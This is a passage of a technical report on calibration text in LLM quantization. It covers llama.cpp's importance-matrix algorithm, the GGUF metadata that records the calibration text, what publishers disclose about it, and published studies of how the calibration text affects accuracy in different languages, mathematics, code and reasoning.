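The real formats have larger groups and more levels. Q4_K, which stores most of the weights in a Q4_K_M file, divides each row into sections of 256 weights and each section into eight groups of 32. Each group has its own scale and offset. The software multiplies each integer by the scale and then subtracts the offset, so the integers 0 to 15 can represent negative weights too. With an importance matrix, llama-quantize handles each section as follows.

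1. It computes σ², which is twice the average squared weight in the section.
2. It gives every weight *w* a priority, which is importance × √(σ² + *w*²).
3. For each group, it tries a few dozen step sizes, which divide the range of the weights into anything from 14.1 to 15.9 steps. For each one, it rounds the weights, calculates the scale and offset that best fit the resulting integers, and adds up the squared errors multiplied by the priorities. It keeps the best result.
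4. It stores the eight scales and eight offsets as 6-bit integers, and chooses the common step for these with a similar search, in which each group counts according to the total priority of its weights.
5. It rounds every weight once more, to the nearest level that the stored scale and offset allow.

The square root in step 2, which is not part of the derivation, makes large weights count for more than the text alone would justify. If two columns are equally important, a weight three times the typical size (the root mean square) gets about 2.3 times the priority of a weight near zero. The effect on the two-weight example is small. If the rest of the section has the same average squared weight, the scales become 0.82, 0.97 and 0.65. The 2-bit format, Q2_K, uses the same expression without doubling the average in step 1.

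Because of step 5, the calibration text cannot cause an individual weight to be rounded to a level other than its nearest, as it can in GPTQ. It can still change many of the stored integers, because changing a group's scale moves all the levels in the group. For example, if a weight lies 10.4 steps above the bottom of the range, the software stores a 10. If the scale shrinks by 2%, the same weight lies 10.6 steps up, and the software stores an 11.

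All rows of a weight matrix share one list of importance values because they all receive the same inputs. Only the ratios between these values affect the choice of a group's scale, so doubling every value doesn't change the scale. Users can restrict the importance matrix to certain parts of the model with the options `--include-weights` and `--exclude-weights`. The documentation describes both in the same words, but in the llama.cpp code `--exclude-weights` removes the named parts. Two publishers can therefore produce different files from the same importance matrix if they set these options differently.

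An importance matrix changes both the priority given to each weight and how thoroughly the Q4_K code searches, so comparing files made with and without one doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration text. Without a matrix, the code calculates priorities from the weights alone, using a formula that also favors large weights. It also searches in steps twice as wide and rounds the scales and offsets without any search. Some of the improvement that people credit to calibration may therefore come from the finer search. A matrix with a 1 in every position would separate the two effects, because it would trigger the finer search without favoring any column.

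### Experts that the text never reaches

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain dozens or hundreds of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces the computation per token, but it also means that each expert processes only part of the calibration text. If a layer has 128 experts and uses 8 for each token, the average expert receives a sixteenth of the text, which is fewer than 19,000 of the 298,496 tokens in bartowski's calibration set.

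Routers do not divide tokens evenly, however. An expert that responds mostly to a language or subject missing from the calibration text may receive no tokens, so llama-imatrix has no activations to average for it.

llama-imatrix keeps a separate token count for each expert, and when it saves the matrix it warns the user about any gap. With 2 of 128 experts unreached, the message reports partial data at 98.44%. compilade added the warning for the new format to help publishers judge how much of a model their text covers. Saving goes ahead anyway. When llama-quantize later finds an expert with a count of zero, it sets the importance of all that expert's columns to 1. The priority in step 2 then depends only on the weights, so the software quantizes that expert as if nobody had supplied a text, though still with the finer search.

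This fallback to a neutral value is sensible, and better than the earlier behavior. llama.cpp stores all the experts of a layer together in one array. Before July 2025, the old format left out entries with partial data, so one expert that the calibration data never reached could leave the whole layer without importance values. That month, llama.cpp began filling the gaps in the old format with the same neutral value.

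However, the check catches only counts of exactly zero. If a single token reaches an expert, llama-quantize uses that token's squared inputs as the expert's importance values. A column that is near zero on that token then has almost no influence on the scales, even if it is large on most of the text that the expert normally handles. The program gives no warning, and an expert with one token may well come out worse than one with none. Finding such experts requires reading the counts in the matrix file, which is not possible with the old format because it does not keep separate counts for each expert.

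### Where the matrix matters most

An importance matrix can recover only accuracy that quantization would otherwise lose, and that loss shrinks quickly as the bits increase. llama.cpp lists the rise in perplexity for each format on Llama 3 8B, and its documentation gives the actual bits per weight on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B:

| Format | Bits per weight | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
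| Q2_K | 3.16 | 3.52 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 0.66 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 0.18 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 0.057 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 0.022 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 0.003 |

(The bits per weight exceed the number in the format's name because files also hold scales, and because most formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision.)

The developers do not state whether they used a matrix for these measurements, so the table cannot show how much one helps. It does show the most that one could help. At Q6_K, even a perfect matrix could lower perplexity by only about 0.02. At Q2_K, the loss is 20 times as large as at Q4_K_M, so recovering a tenth of it would lower perplexity more than eliminating the whole loss at Q4_K_M. For some of the smallest formats, llama-quantize stops if there is no matrix.

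Direct comparisons on recent models are scarce, and the clearest one comes from outside llama.cpp. LLM Compressor has adopted the same E[*x*²] weighting for its own scale search, and vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* gives results for Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, with 128 weights sharing a scale. The full-precision model has a perplexity of 6.24 on WikiText-2. Round-to-nearest raises this to 6.96, and adding importance weighting lowers it to 6.85, which reverses about 15% of the increase. GPTQ alone reached 6.92 and AWQ 6.89, so importance weighting did best of the three, although it uses the calibration text in the simplest way. Combining it with GPTQ gave 6.83.

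This result comes from one model and one test, and LLM Compressor's search differs from the K-quant procedure, so the numbers do not carry over exactly. Still, the drop in perplexity of about 1.5% matches ikawrakow's early measurement on the first LLaMA 7B, where adding a matrix lowered the perplexity of the Q4_0 format from 6.12 to 6.03. The matrix therefore brings a small gain at 4 bits. The results for GPTQ and AWQ suggest a larger gain at 3 bits and below, but the comparison at 4 bits cannot show how much larger.

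EAddario (2025) proposes using the importance matrix to help choose the bit widths themselves. The user would set a target, such as a file size of 1.5 GB or an average of 4.5 bits per weight. The software would estimate the error of each part of the model in every available format, using a sample of its rows weighted by the importance matrix, and choose the combination with the lowest total error that fits the target. The calibration text would then help determine which layers get 2 bits and which get 6, a much larger effect than moving a scale from 0.80 to 0.96.

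## What a quantized file records about its calibration text

A GGUF file begins with metadata, a list of named entries such as the model's name and license, and the weights follow. When llama-quantize uses an importance matrix, it adds up to four entries about the calibration. llama.cpp's *quantize.cpp*, the program's source code, defines them:

| Entry | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
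| quantize.imatrix.file | path of the matrix file | the publisher's llama-quantize command |
| quantize.imatrix.dataset | path of the text file | the publisher's llama-imatrix command, by way of the matrix |
| quantize.imatrix.entries_count | number of weight arrays with importance values | llama-quantize counts them |
| quantize.imatrix.chunks_count | number of chunks of text | the matrix |

The first two entries are names and the last two are counts. None is a digest, and neither program computes one. A publisher could rewrite every sentence of a file called calibration.txt, keep it at about the same length, and quantize the model again. The weights would change, but all four entries would stay the same.

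Pierrick Hymbert added the entries in April 2024, in pull request 6658. According to the commit message in llama.cpp, llama-imatrix began saving the name of the text file inside the matrix, and llama-quantize began copying that name into the model. Matrices made before then don't contain a name for llama-quantize to copy.

### The path as typed

Both name entries hold whatever the publisher typed in the command. If the publisher typed calibration.txt, the model file contains that name. If they typed /home/ana/models/calibration.txt, it contains the whole path, including the user name.

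llama-quantize keeps only the first 127 characters of each name. In a long path the file name comes last, so it is the first part to go. A path of 150 characters would keep most of its folders and lose its final 23 characters, which would probably include the name of the text. This limit comes from a fixed buffer in llama.cpp. ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification of the GGUF format, allows strings of practically any length.

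Some complete file names identify the calibration text better than others. llama.cpp's documentation suggests wiki.train.raw as calibration text, so a reader who finds that name in a model can guess that the publisher used the training split of WikiText, though the publisher may have shortened the file or added to it. A name like calibration.txt doesn't refer to any publicly known file.

### Merged and piped texts

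Publishers can build an importance matrix from several texts by merging earlier matrices. In the GGUF matrix format, llama.cpp stores the names of all the texts. llama-quantize reads and prints the whole list but copies only the first name into the model. A comment in the code marks this as unfinished: "TODO: list multiple datasets when there are more than one".

The older .dat format has room for one name, and llama-imatrix chooses it by a different rule. If the publisher adds new text during the merge, the program saves the name of that text. Otherwise it saves the last name on the list. The same merge can therefore put different names into the finished model. In this table, the publisher merges matrices made from wiki.txt, code.txt and polish.txt, in that order:

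| How the publisher made the matrix | Names in the matrix | Name in the model |
|---|---|---|
| From wiki.txt alone | wiki.txt | wiki.txt |
| Three matrices merged, saved as GGUF | wiki.txt, code.txt, polish.txt | wiki.txt |
| Three matrices merged, saved as .dat | polish.txt | polish.txt |
| From text piped in through standard input | /dev/stdin | /dev/stdin |
| As a .dat file, before April 2024 | none | no entry |

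The chunk count covers all the merged texts. If wiki.txt supplied 50 of 600 chunks, the model's metadata would list wiki.txt with a count of 600 chunks, and a reader would naturally conclude that the whole calibration text came from Wikipedia. The matrix lists all three names but not how much text came from each, so it only partly corrects this impression.

On Linux and macOS, a publisher can pipe calibration text from another program straight into llama-imatrix by giving it the path /dev/stdin in place of a file name. The quantized model then contains that path and no information about the text, which may never have been saved as a file.

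A publisher can also pass the text itself on the command line, in which case there is no file name. In the GGUF format, the list of names is then empty. llama-quantize tries to print the first name without checking that there is one, so it would probably crash.

### What the counts tell a reader

Readers can't work out the amount of text from the chunk count alone, because llama-quantize doesn't copy the chunk length into the model. A count of 400 means 204,800 tokens if each chunk had the default 512 tokens, and 819,200 if each had 2,048. The publisher may also have skipped some chunks at the start or stopped early, and the count includes only the chunks that the model processed.

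Merging importance matrices can change the recorded chunk count without changing the calibration text. Each time llama-imatrix loads a matrix, it recalculates the number of chunks by dividing the largest token count in the matrix by the current chunk length. A matrix made from 100 chunks of 2,048 tokens therefore comes out of a merge at the default setting as 400 chunks of 512. The total number of tokens is still right, but the model processed the text in chunks of 2,048, and chunk length affects the activations.

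The format can also store only one chunk length. If a publisher used two chunk lengths, as aney did, and merged the two runs with the standard tool, the matrix would record a single length for both.

The other count, the number of entries, depends more on the model than on the text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks with seven weight matrices each, so any calibration text gives 224 entries. The count rises to 225 if the publisher set llama-imatrix to include output.weight, and it falls if the publisher set llama-quantize to ignore the importance matrix for some weights, because llama-quantize removes those entries before counting. A reader who knows the model's structure can notice an unusual count, but can't tell from it which weights the publisher left out.

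None of the four entries records whether the publisher used `--parse-special`, the option for text in a chat format, and there is no entry for the software version. llama-quantize prints its build information on the screen when it starts, and the publisher has to copy it from there.

### No standard entry for calibration text

None of the standard metadata entries in the GGUF specification is for calibration text. The closest in name is general.datasets, but ggml defines it as the datasets "that the model was trained upon". A publisher who put the calibration text there would suggest that the model had learned from it.

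Other standard entries record who quantized the model, the version of the quantization format, and the type of most of the weights. Several more give the parent model's name, author, version, web address and identifiers. The specification has no entry for a digest of either the parent model's weights or the calibration text.

The specification allows the weights in a file to differ from the original model's because of quantization, but states that "any such deviations should be recorded in the metadata" or in the definition of the architecture. On a strict reading, this would include the calibration text, which helps determine how the weights deviate. It could also mean only the format of each weight array, since a program needs no other record of the quantization to load the file. This second reading fits the rest of the document better, because the specification's stated goal is for a file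 to contain all the information needed to load a model.

The four entries are therefore a convention of llama-quantize, and other software that produces GGUF files can omit them. The specification lets any community define its own entries, and a widely used one may become standard. GGUF also supports lists and long strings, so the format allows a publisher to list every calibration text or add a digest. A SHA-256 digest takes 64 characters in hexadecimal and would fit even in llama-quantize's 127-character buffer.

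### Why publishers delete the names

Some publishers remove the two names before uploading a model to avoid exposing details of their computers. *Quantizing Gemma 4's MTP drafters*, a point.free blog post about preparing models for local use, objects that llama-quantize "silently embeds" the location of both files on the publisher's computer. Anyone who downloads the model can then read user names, storage pool names and the folder layout, which could help an attacker. The post calls this a leak and adds that llama-quantize has no option to turn it off.

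The paths are absolute, as the post describes them, only if the publisher supplied them in full from the top of the disk, which automated scripts often do. If the publisher runs both programs from the folder that holds the files and types only the file names, the model still includes the calibration text's file name but not its location on the computer.

The entries are easy to remove. Debian's *gguf-new-metadata* (2025) documents a standard tool that copies a GGUF file without the entries the user lists. According to a point.free post, this takes 5 to 15 seconds per gigabyte and leaves the weights unchanged. In the post's example, the new file is about 190 bytes smaller, and the post recommends checking that it has exactly two fewer entries than the original.

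The two counts stay, because they contain no paths. This leaves a trace, since llama-quantize always writes the matrix's file name when it writes the number of entries. The pattern of missing entries can thus help a reader work out what happened:

| Entries present | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four | The publisher used a matrix and left the metadata alone |
| Both counts, no names | Somebody deleted the names |
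| Matrix file and number of entries only | The matrix dates from before April 2024, or somebody deleted the other two |
| None | The publisher used no matrix, or an older or different program, or somebody deleted all four |

The last row is the least informative, because a model quantized without calibration text has the same metadata as one whose publisher removed all mention of it. The weights might help tell them apart, but only for someone who has the full-precision model and quantizes it again.

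The commands in the blog post would leave the path in a GGUF matrix, which keeps its list of texts under another name, imatrix.datasets. A publisher who cleaned the model files and uploaded them with the matrix would still expose the path. llama.cpp won't load a GGUF matrix without the list, so the publisher would have to replace the path with something harmless instead of deleting the list, or enter a short path in the first place.

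Deleting the calibration file's path for privacy loses little useful information when the path is /home/ana/models/calibration.txt, because that file name doesn't identify the text, but it loses more when the file is wiki.train.raw. The blog post's method removes the whole entry in either case, though keeping only the file name would hide the computer's directories just as well.

### Editing the entries

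Anyone can also change the entries. The `--override-kv` option in llama-quantize sets any metadata entry to a value the user types, and the program uses the same mechanism to write its own four. Its COPY mode copies the weights without quantizing them, so a person can use both to copy a finished model with identical weights but a different name for the calibration text. The help text warns users to take care with the option, but the program doesn't check whether the new value is true.

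The same option can add a dataset name to an uncalibrated model. A publisher could quantize without a matrix, enter wiki.train.raw as the dataset, and upload a file whose metadata suggests that WikiText guided the rounding. The publisher would gain little from this at 4 bits, where a matrix helps only slightly. A false name would be more useful to someone who had calibrated on a text chosen to cause harm and wanted the file to look ordinary.

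Editing the metadata changes the digest of the whole file. If a publisher posts the original upload's digest somewhere else, readers can detect a copy that a third party has altered, but they can't tell from the digest alone whether the weights or only the metadata changed. They also can't use it to detect a false name that the publisher entered before computing the digest.

The entries are unsigned, and whoever last handled the file could have changed them. They are probably accurate in most cases, since the software writes them automatically and few people have a reason to alter them. They help identify the calibration text if the publisher is honest, but they offer almost no protection against a dishonest one.

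### GPTQ, AWQ and LLM Compressor

Publishers usually release GPTQ and AWQ models as weight files with a separate configuration file. To load a model, software needs the bit width, the number of weights that share a scale, and a list of the layers still in full precision. It doesn't need any information about the calibration text, so the model runs just as well if the publisher leaves that information out.

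The settings of the quantization tool set a limit on what such a record could contain. LLM Compressor's *llmcompressor.args.dataset_arguments* lists the settings that describe the calibration data to the library. Even if a publisher saved all of them, some questions would remain:

| Setting | Default | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Name and configuration of the dataset | none | which revision of the dataset |
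| Number of samples | 512 | which rows |
| Shuffling | on | the random seed |
| Maximum length of a sample | 384 tokens | how many tokens the shorter samples supplied |
| Preprocessing function | none | the code of the function |

With the default settings, the text has at most 196,608 tokens. The missing seed matters most, because there are more than 10⁸⁰⁰ ways to choose 512 rows from a dataset of 10,000, and the saved settings would fit every one. Turning shuffling off avoids most of this problem, because the library then normally takes the rows in order, and the dataset's name, revision and number of samples are enough to find them again.

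The revision matters because owners of Hugging Face datasets correct errors, remove documents after complaints and add new material, usually without renaming the dataset. LLM Compressor has no dedicated setting for the revision, though a general dictionary of extra options might include one. It also accepts data from DVC, a version-control tool for datasets, which a publisher could use to point to an exact version.

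Preprocessing is harder to record than the rest. The setting accepts the name of a function or the function itself, which may be a few lines in the publisher's own script joining a question to its answer or converting a conversation into the model's chat format. Two publishers who select the same rows but format them differently run different tokens through the model. The earlier experiment that scrambled token order shows that this can affect quality, though ordinary formatting differences are much milder.

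The list also contains settings that change how the library takes measurements from the text. One, on by default, makes it calibrate all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. llama.cpp doesn't do this, so the two programs can get different measurements from the same text, in addition to rounding differently.

The calibration text of GGUF files made with llama-quantize is better documented than their reputation suggests. The program writes a name and two counts into the file, and they stay there unless somebody removes them. With GPTQ and AWQ, the text is usually described only if the publisher does so on the model's page.

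### What publishers disclose

The publishers' own pages can hold much more than the files do. The table compares seven examples, several of which appeared earlier in connection with the choice of text:

| Publisher and model | Description of the text | Is the text public? | What identifies the exact text |
|---|---|---|---|
| bartowski, Qwen3.8 27B | prose, reasoning and tool use | yes, with the matrix | the text itself |
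| bartowski, Sailor2 20B (2024) | a link to a GitHub snippet page | yes | a link whose contents can change |
| legraphista, in *K2-IMat-GGUF* | a file called imatrix.dataset | yes | the text itself |
| Unsloth | "diverse sources", for coding agents, chat and many languages | no, only the matrix | nothing |
| aney, Ornith 1.0 9B | 4 million tokens | no, only the matrix | nothing |
| Publisher in the discussion thread on imatrix text | groups_merged.txt and other text | in part | nothing for the other text |
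| Publisher of a model hosted by FriendliAI | NVIDIA's default mix, 2,048 samples | partly behind an access request | dataset names and a count, but no rows |

Seven examples can't show how common each practice is. They leave out some prolific publishers, such as mradermacher, as well as the quantized versions that model makers release themselves. They probably also make publishers look more open than they are, since a publisher who discloses nothing is hard to include in a comparison of disclosures.

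legraphista shows how little work full disclosure takes. The repository contains the quantized models and, next to them, the calibration text as a single file of 280 kB. That is about 70,000 tokens if the text is ordinary English, a quarter of the usual amount for GPTQ. Hugging Face also gives each upload a commit identifier, in this case 22e2537, which is the start of a hash. A reader can cite that identifier and be sure that others will find the same version of the file, although the publisher never had to compute a digest.

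Even when a publisher uploads the calibration text alongside a model, the reader can't be sure the model was made with that text. The publisher may upload an improved version and forget that some older models came from the previous one. The GGUF file records the text's name, but both versions may have the same name. The reader has to trust the publisher, or run the text through the model again and compare the results.

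Unsloth and aney release the importance matrix without the calibration text. llama.cpp's llama-quantize never reads the text, so anyone with the matrix, the full-precision model and the settings can repeat the rounding and check that the publisher didn't tamper with the weights. But without the text, they can't find out whether it covered their language or subject, or whether its author chose it to favor certain behavior.

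### Reasons for withholding the text

Publishers seldom explain why they keep the calibration text private, and the one in the discussion thread gave no reason. The reason point.free gave, to avoid exposing information about the computer, applies to the file path, not the text. A publisher with only that concern could upload the text under a neutral name.

Confidentiality, access terms and copyright can make calibration text hard to publish. A company's fine-tuning data, which Qwen recommends for calibration, may contain customer conversations or internal documents. A publisher who uses NVIDIA's default mix may not be free to share samples from its gated dataset. Collections of web pages and books contain copyrighted passages, and someone allowed to run them through a model on a private machine may not have the right to republish them.

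A publisher can identify the text despite these obstacles to publishing it. A digest of a confidential file reveals almost nothing about its contents if the file is long and hard to guess. It would also commit the publisher to one exact text. For a gated dataset, the publisher can give the revision and row numbers so that anyone with access can assemble the same samples. llama-quantize could write a digest automatically, as it now writes the path, if llama-imatrix computed one when it read the file. The digest would be a better identifier than the path and would remove point.free's reason for deleting the path.

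## Effects on accuracy, languages and reasoning

Williams and Aletras found that accuracy could vary substantially with the calibration text. A few months later, Paglieri, Dash and colleagues concluded in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) that the choice of text hardly affects newer models. The results differ partly because the two groups chose different methods and models. Both groups tested only English, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Later studies of other languages, mathematics and long chains of reasoning found much larger effects, though not for every method.

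### Five sources of ordinary English

Williams and Aletras compressed nine models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and OPT families, each with roughly 7 to 33 billion weights, using every combination of four methods and 50 calibration sets. They ran the resulting 1,800 models through ten tests of commonsense and reading and a perplexity test. The calibration sets came from C4, news articles, English Wikipedia, and two collections of training text for language models, RedPajama and RefinedWeb.

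Only two of the methods, GPTQ and its relative SpQR, quantize the model. SpQR keeps outlier weights in higher precision. SparseGPT and Wanda instead prune the model, here by setting half of its weights to zero. Pruning on this scale damages the model far more than 4-bit quantization does, and the calibration text helps determine which weights are kept.

Scores in the paper varied most for pruned models. LLaMA 7B, pruned with SparseGPT, scored from 52.7% to 61.7% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, depending on which of ten C4 samples guided the pruning. RTE has far fewer questions than the other tests, so its scores also vary more by chance. The quantized models' scores varied much less. These are LLaMA 7B's average scores on the ten tests, in percent. At full precision it scores 64.3.

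| Calibration text | GPTQ | SpQR | SparseGPT (pruning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 63.2 | 64.1 | 53.9 |
| News articles | 63.1 | 63.8 | 52.5 |
| RedPajama | 63.2 | 64.0 | 53.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 63.3 | 64.1 | 54.0 |
| Wikipedia | 63.2 | 63.9 | 52.0 |

With GPTQ, the five averages stayed within half a point of each other on all nine models, and usually within 0.2 or 0.3.

Individual samples differ more than sources do. Across all 50 sets, the gap between the best and worst GPTQ version of a model was 0.9 to 1.6 points, compared with 2.4 to 4.8 points for SparseGPT. Most of the GPTQ gap seems due to chance. Samples from a single source typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 points, and 50 random draws from a normal distribution usually span about 4.5 standard deviations, or 0.9 to 1.4 points. Paglieri and colleagues similarly objected that most of the reported differences lie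 within two standard deviations of each other.

So there is little reason to prefer Wikipedia to C4, or the reverse, for this kind of use. But the quantized files still differ. Quantizing OPT 6.7B with GPTQ lowered its score by 0.8 points on average, and the best and worst calibration samples gave scores 1.6 points apart. Anyone who compares two quantization methods using one sample each could credit a method with a gain that came from the sample.

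The amount of calibration text mattered little. GPTQ gave LLaMA 7B a perplexity of 6.13 with a single sample of 2,048 tokens and 5.90 with 128 samples, compared with 5.68 at full precision.

Models with similar perplexity can also differ in ability. When Williams and Aletras pruned Vicuna 7B with ten samples of news articles, its perplexity had a standard deviation of only 0.18 around an average of 12.72, yet its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%. Quantized models probably vary less than pruned ones, but this result is a reason for caution with the many studies that report only perplexity.

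### Punctuation in place of prose

Paglieri and colleagues calibrated six models on strings of random punctuation marks and spaces, and compared the results with calibration on RedPajama. The models were OPT 6.7B, the 7B or 8B versions of Llama 1, 2 and 3, Mistral 7B, and Command-R 35B. Much of the early quantization research used OPT, a model family from 2022.

Calibrating on the punctuation clearly hurt OPT 6.7B at 4 bits, in both perplexity and accuracy. The newer models did about as well as they had with RedPajama. With SmoothQuant at 8 bits, even OPT did about equally well with either calibration text.

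The researchers also calibrated models on two test sets, ARC-Challenge and PIQA, with the answers included, then scored the models on the same questions. They found no statistically significant gain, although this experiment should have shown one if matching the calibration text to the task helped these models.

A third experiment used FLORES+, a set of 2,009 sentences translated into 205 languages. The newer models kept their scores on three English tests after calibration on languages other than English. OPT lost much of its accuracy when calibrated on most languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

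They attribute this to the newer models having similar activation patterns whatever the text. In those models, one or two channels carry the largest values in English, other languages and strings of punctuation, whereas OPT's pattern changes with the language and its outliers are larger. They suspect the difference comes from OPT's training in the FP16 number format, because the newer models used bfloat16, which handles extreme values better.

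*DuQuant* (2024) supports this account. It found that the choice of calibration dataset made relatively little difference to a quantized LLaMA-2 7B. It also tried calibrating on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and attributed the outliers more to the model's layers than to the text. *SpectrumQuant* (2026) also fits this account, with broadly consistent results on three datasets.

These results are reassuring for a publisher who worries about picking the wrong English web pages. However, Paglieri and colleagues tested only English ability. They showed that calibrating on Thai does little harm to a newer model's English, but not how calibrating on English affects its Thai.

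### Ten languages

Chimoto and colleagues tested how the language of the calibration text affects quantized models. They quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using eight calibration texts of equal size. One was the usual English text, and four were machine translations of it into French, Swahili, Chinese and isiXhosa, a Bantu language of South Africa. The other three mixed languages from the multilingual version of C4. The researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles in ten languages, seven of them African.

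The averages for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows. The full-precision model scored 15.82, and plain 4-bit rounding without any text scored 19.65.

| Calibration text | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21.62 | 14.88 |
| French | 21.18 | 15.00 |
| Chinese | 21.34 | 14.81 |
| Swahili | 24.88 | 14.74 |
| isiXhosa | 19.85 | 14.53 |
| Random mix, languages not balanced | 19.47 | 14.73 |
| Even mix of 112 languages | 19.32 | 14.64 |
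| Equal parts of the ten test languages | 18.10 | 14.71 |

The best and worst calibration texts give scores about 3% apart with AWQ, but with GPTQ the worst score is 37% higher than the best. Replacing English calibration text with equal parts of the ten languages lowered GPTQ's perplexity in all ten, slightly in English (8.30 to 8.18) and much more in Hausa (19.00 to 14.30) and Sesotho (28.45 to 20.69).

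The Swahili text hurt the GPTQ version of Llama more than the paper's word "slightly" suggests. Perplexity rose in all ten languages, including Swahili, where it went from 8.73 to 9.63. Accuracy on the French part of Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages, was 57.5% with English calibration text and 44.0% with Swahili. But the same Swahili text lowered GPTQ's average perplexity on Qwen2.5 from 18.00 to 17.19, so the harm came from the combination of text and model.

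Chimoto and colleagues think the Swahili text produced too narrow a range of activations, so larger values on other text exceeded a limit. That seems inconsistent with their GPTQ set-up, which rounds only weights and sets no limit on activations. A more likely cause is that the translated text barely used some combinations of inputs, and rounding errors accumulated there.

The variety of the calibration text seems to matter as much as its language. Calibrating GPTQ on mathematics problems alone gave an average perplexity of 24.93, about as bad as with Swahili. Program code alone, which has a wide range of names and symbols, gave 19.26, better than English prose. For AWQ, French was the only calibration language that raised the average, from 14.88 to 15.00, and it still slightly improved results on French text.

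These results call for caution. GPTQ calibrated on any of the five single-language texts did worse than plain rounding, which uses no text, although GPTQ usually matched or beat plain rounding in experiments by Frantar, Lin and their colleagues. A weakness in this GPTQ set-up could have exaggerated its sensitivity to the calibration text. AWQ scored better than the full-precision model, which is odd for a method that only adds error. The improvement came mainly from the African languages, while English got worse. IsiXhosa also has a large effect on the average, because its full-precision perplexity of 69.3 accounts for 44% of the ten-language total.

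The gains from mixed calibration text were also less convincing on tasks than on perplexity. When the text had equal parts of the ten languages, accuracy on a story-completion test rose from 65.0% to 65.8%, with error bars of 0.6 points on each figure. The evidence that poor calibration text can harm a model is stronger than the evidence that good text brings a useful gain.

In two further checks, the same team found little sensitivity to the calibration text. On BLOOMZ 7B, which was trained on 46 languages, the even mix of 112 languages did slightly worse than English text in all five languages reported, by at most 1.3%. With Any4, a newer method that learns which 4-bit values to use, the averages for Qwen2.5 across all eight texts ranged from 30.84 to 31.12, a spread of less than 1%. English text scored 30.88, better than most of the other texts.

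### Mathematics and code

Commonsense questions may be too easy to show the effect of calibration text, so He, Yin and colleagues also tested mathematical problem solving and programming in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025). They quantized Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits, calibrating either on WikiText or on questions from a single subject. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with WikiText and then with text from the matching subject.

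| Model and method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GPTQ | 31.2 → 36.9 | 34.8 → 39.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, AWQ | 36.5 → 41.9 | 38.7 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ | 35.9 → 42.4 | 34.0 → 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ | 47.3 → 54.4 | 62.1 → 68.7 |

Calibration text that matched the task raised scores by 4 to 9 points but worsened other results. When the text consisted of mathematics questions, code scores fell by 2 to 5 points, and the perplexity of the GPTQ version of Llama rose from 16.29 to 19.87. A publisher who calibrates for one ability may weaken another, and a user who doesn't know the calibration text can't tell which.

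The language of the calibration text also affected scores on the same tasks. The GPTQ version of Llama solved 31.2% of the mathematics problems after calibration on English web pages and 16.7% after calibration on Japanese ones. Its code score fell from 34.8% to 13.3% with the least suitable language. Paglieri and colleagues found no such loss when they tested a closely related Llama 3 model on English multiple-choice questions.

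These effects are large enough to matter, but the numbers look unstable. Qwen2.5 with GPTQ scored 57.7% on code with 16 calibration samples and 34.0% with 128, a bigger change than any caused by the subject of the text. He et al. also report a code score for Llama 3 8B of 44.3% with C4 and 34.8% with Wikipedia. In a later table, the GPTQ score with WikiText is again 34.8%, but the score with C4 is only 35.8%. If the two C4 scores come from the same set-up with different random samples, sampling alone moved the result by more than 8 points. The tables list a single score for each setting, without the spread across samples that Williams and Aletras provide, so the 4-to-9-point gains suggest that the subject of the text matters but don't reliably show how much.

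The commonsense scores also conflict with the earlier work. He et al. found that calibrating on commonsense questions raised scores by 3.5 to 6.4 points on a group of tests that includes ARC-Challenge and PIQA. Paglieri et al. found no significant gain on those two tests, even when they calibrated on the test questions themselves. The choice of task can't explain this conflict, and the null result is more credible because Paglieri et al. used a stronger control.

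He and colleagues then built COLA, a procedure for choosing calibration text. It starts from datasets that cover the intended uses and adjusts the length and format of the samples, for example by adding worked reasoning to question-and-answer pairs. It then runs the samples through the full-precision model, clusters them by their activations, and keeps the one closest to the center of each cluster, so that the final set is both varied and typical.

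For general use, COLA improved accuracy only modestly. Llama quantized with AWQ scored 36.5% in mathematics with random WikiText samples, 37.4% with random samples from SlimPajama (another collection of training text), and 37.9% with COLA. Across both models and both quantization methods, COLA beat the best random source by at most about one point.

### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and this text looks little like the Wikipedia articles in WikiText. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared WikiText with the model's own working on mathematics problems as calibration data for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. At full precision, the model's average accuracy over five tests of mathematics, science and programming was 48.7%.

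| Method | What it stores in fewer bits | WikiText | Model's own reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | weights, 3 bits | 28.3 | 38.1 | 9.8 |
| AWQ | weights, 3 bits | 32.8 | 34.6 | 1.8 |
| SmoothQuant | weights, activations and cache, 8 bits | 46.1 | 47.0 | 0.9 |
| KVQuant, simplified | cache, 4 bits | 47.3 | 47.7 | 0.4 |
| FlatQuant | weights, activations and cache, 4 bits | 38.4 | 38.6 | 0.2 |

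(The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again.)

With reasoning text as calibration data, GPTQ gained almost ten points and the other methods gained very little. Most of the improvement came in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems of mixed difficulty, GPTQ's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 71.6%. But its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 27.3% to 23.7%.

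The choice of calibration text also reversed the ranking of the two weight-only methods. AWQ beat GPTQ by 4.5 points with WikiText, but GPTQ beat AWQ by 3.5 points with reasoning text. Because the ranking depends partly on the calibration text, a claim that one method is better for reasoning models should state which text the tester used.

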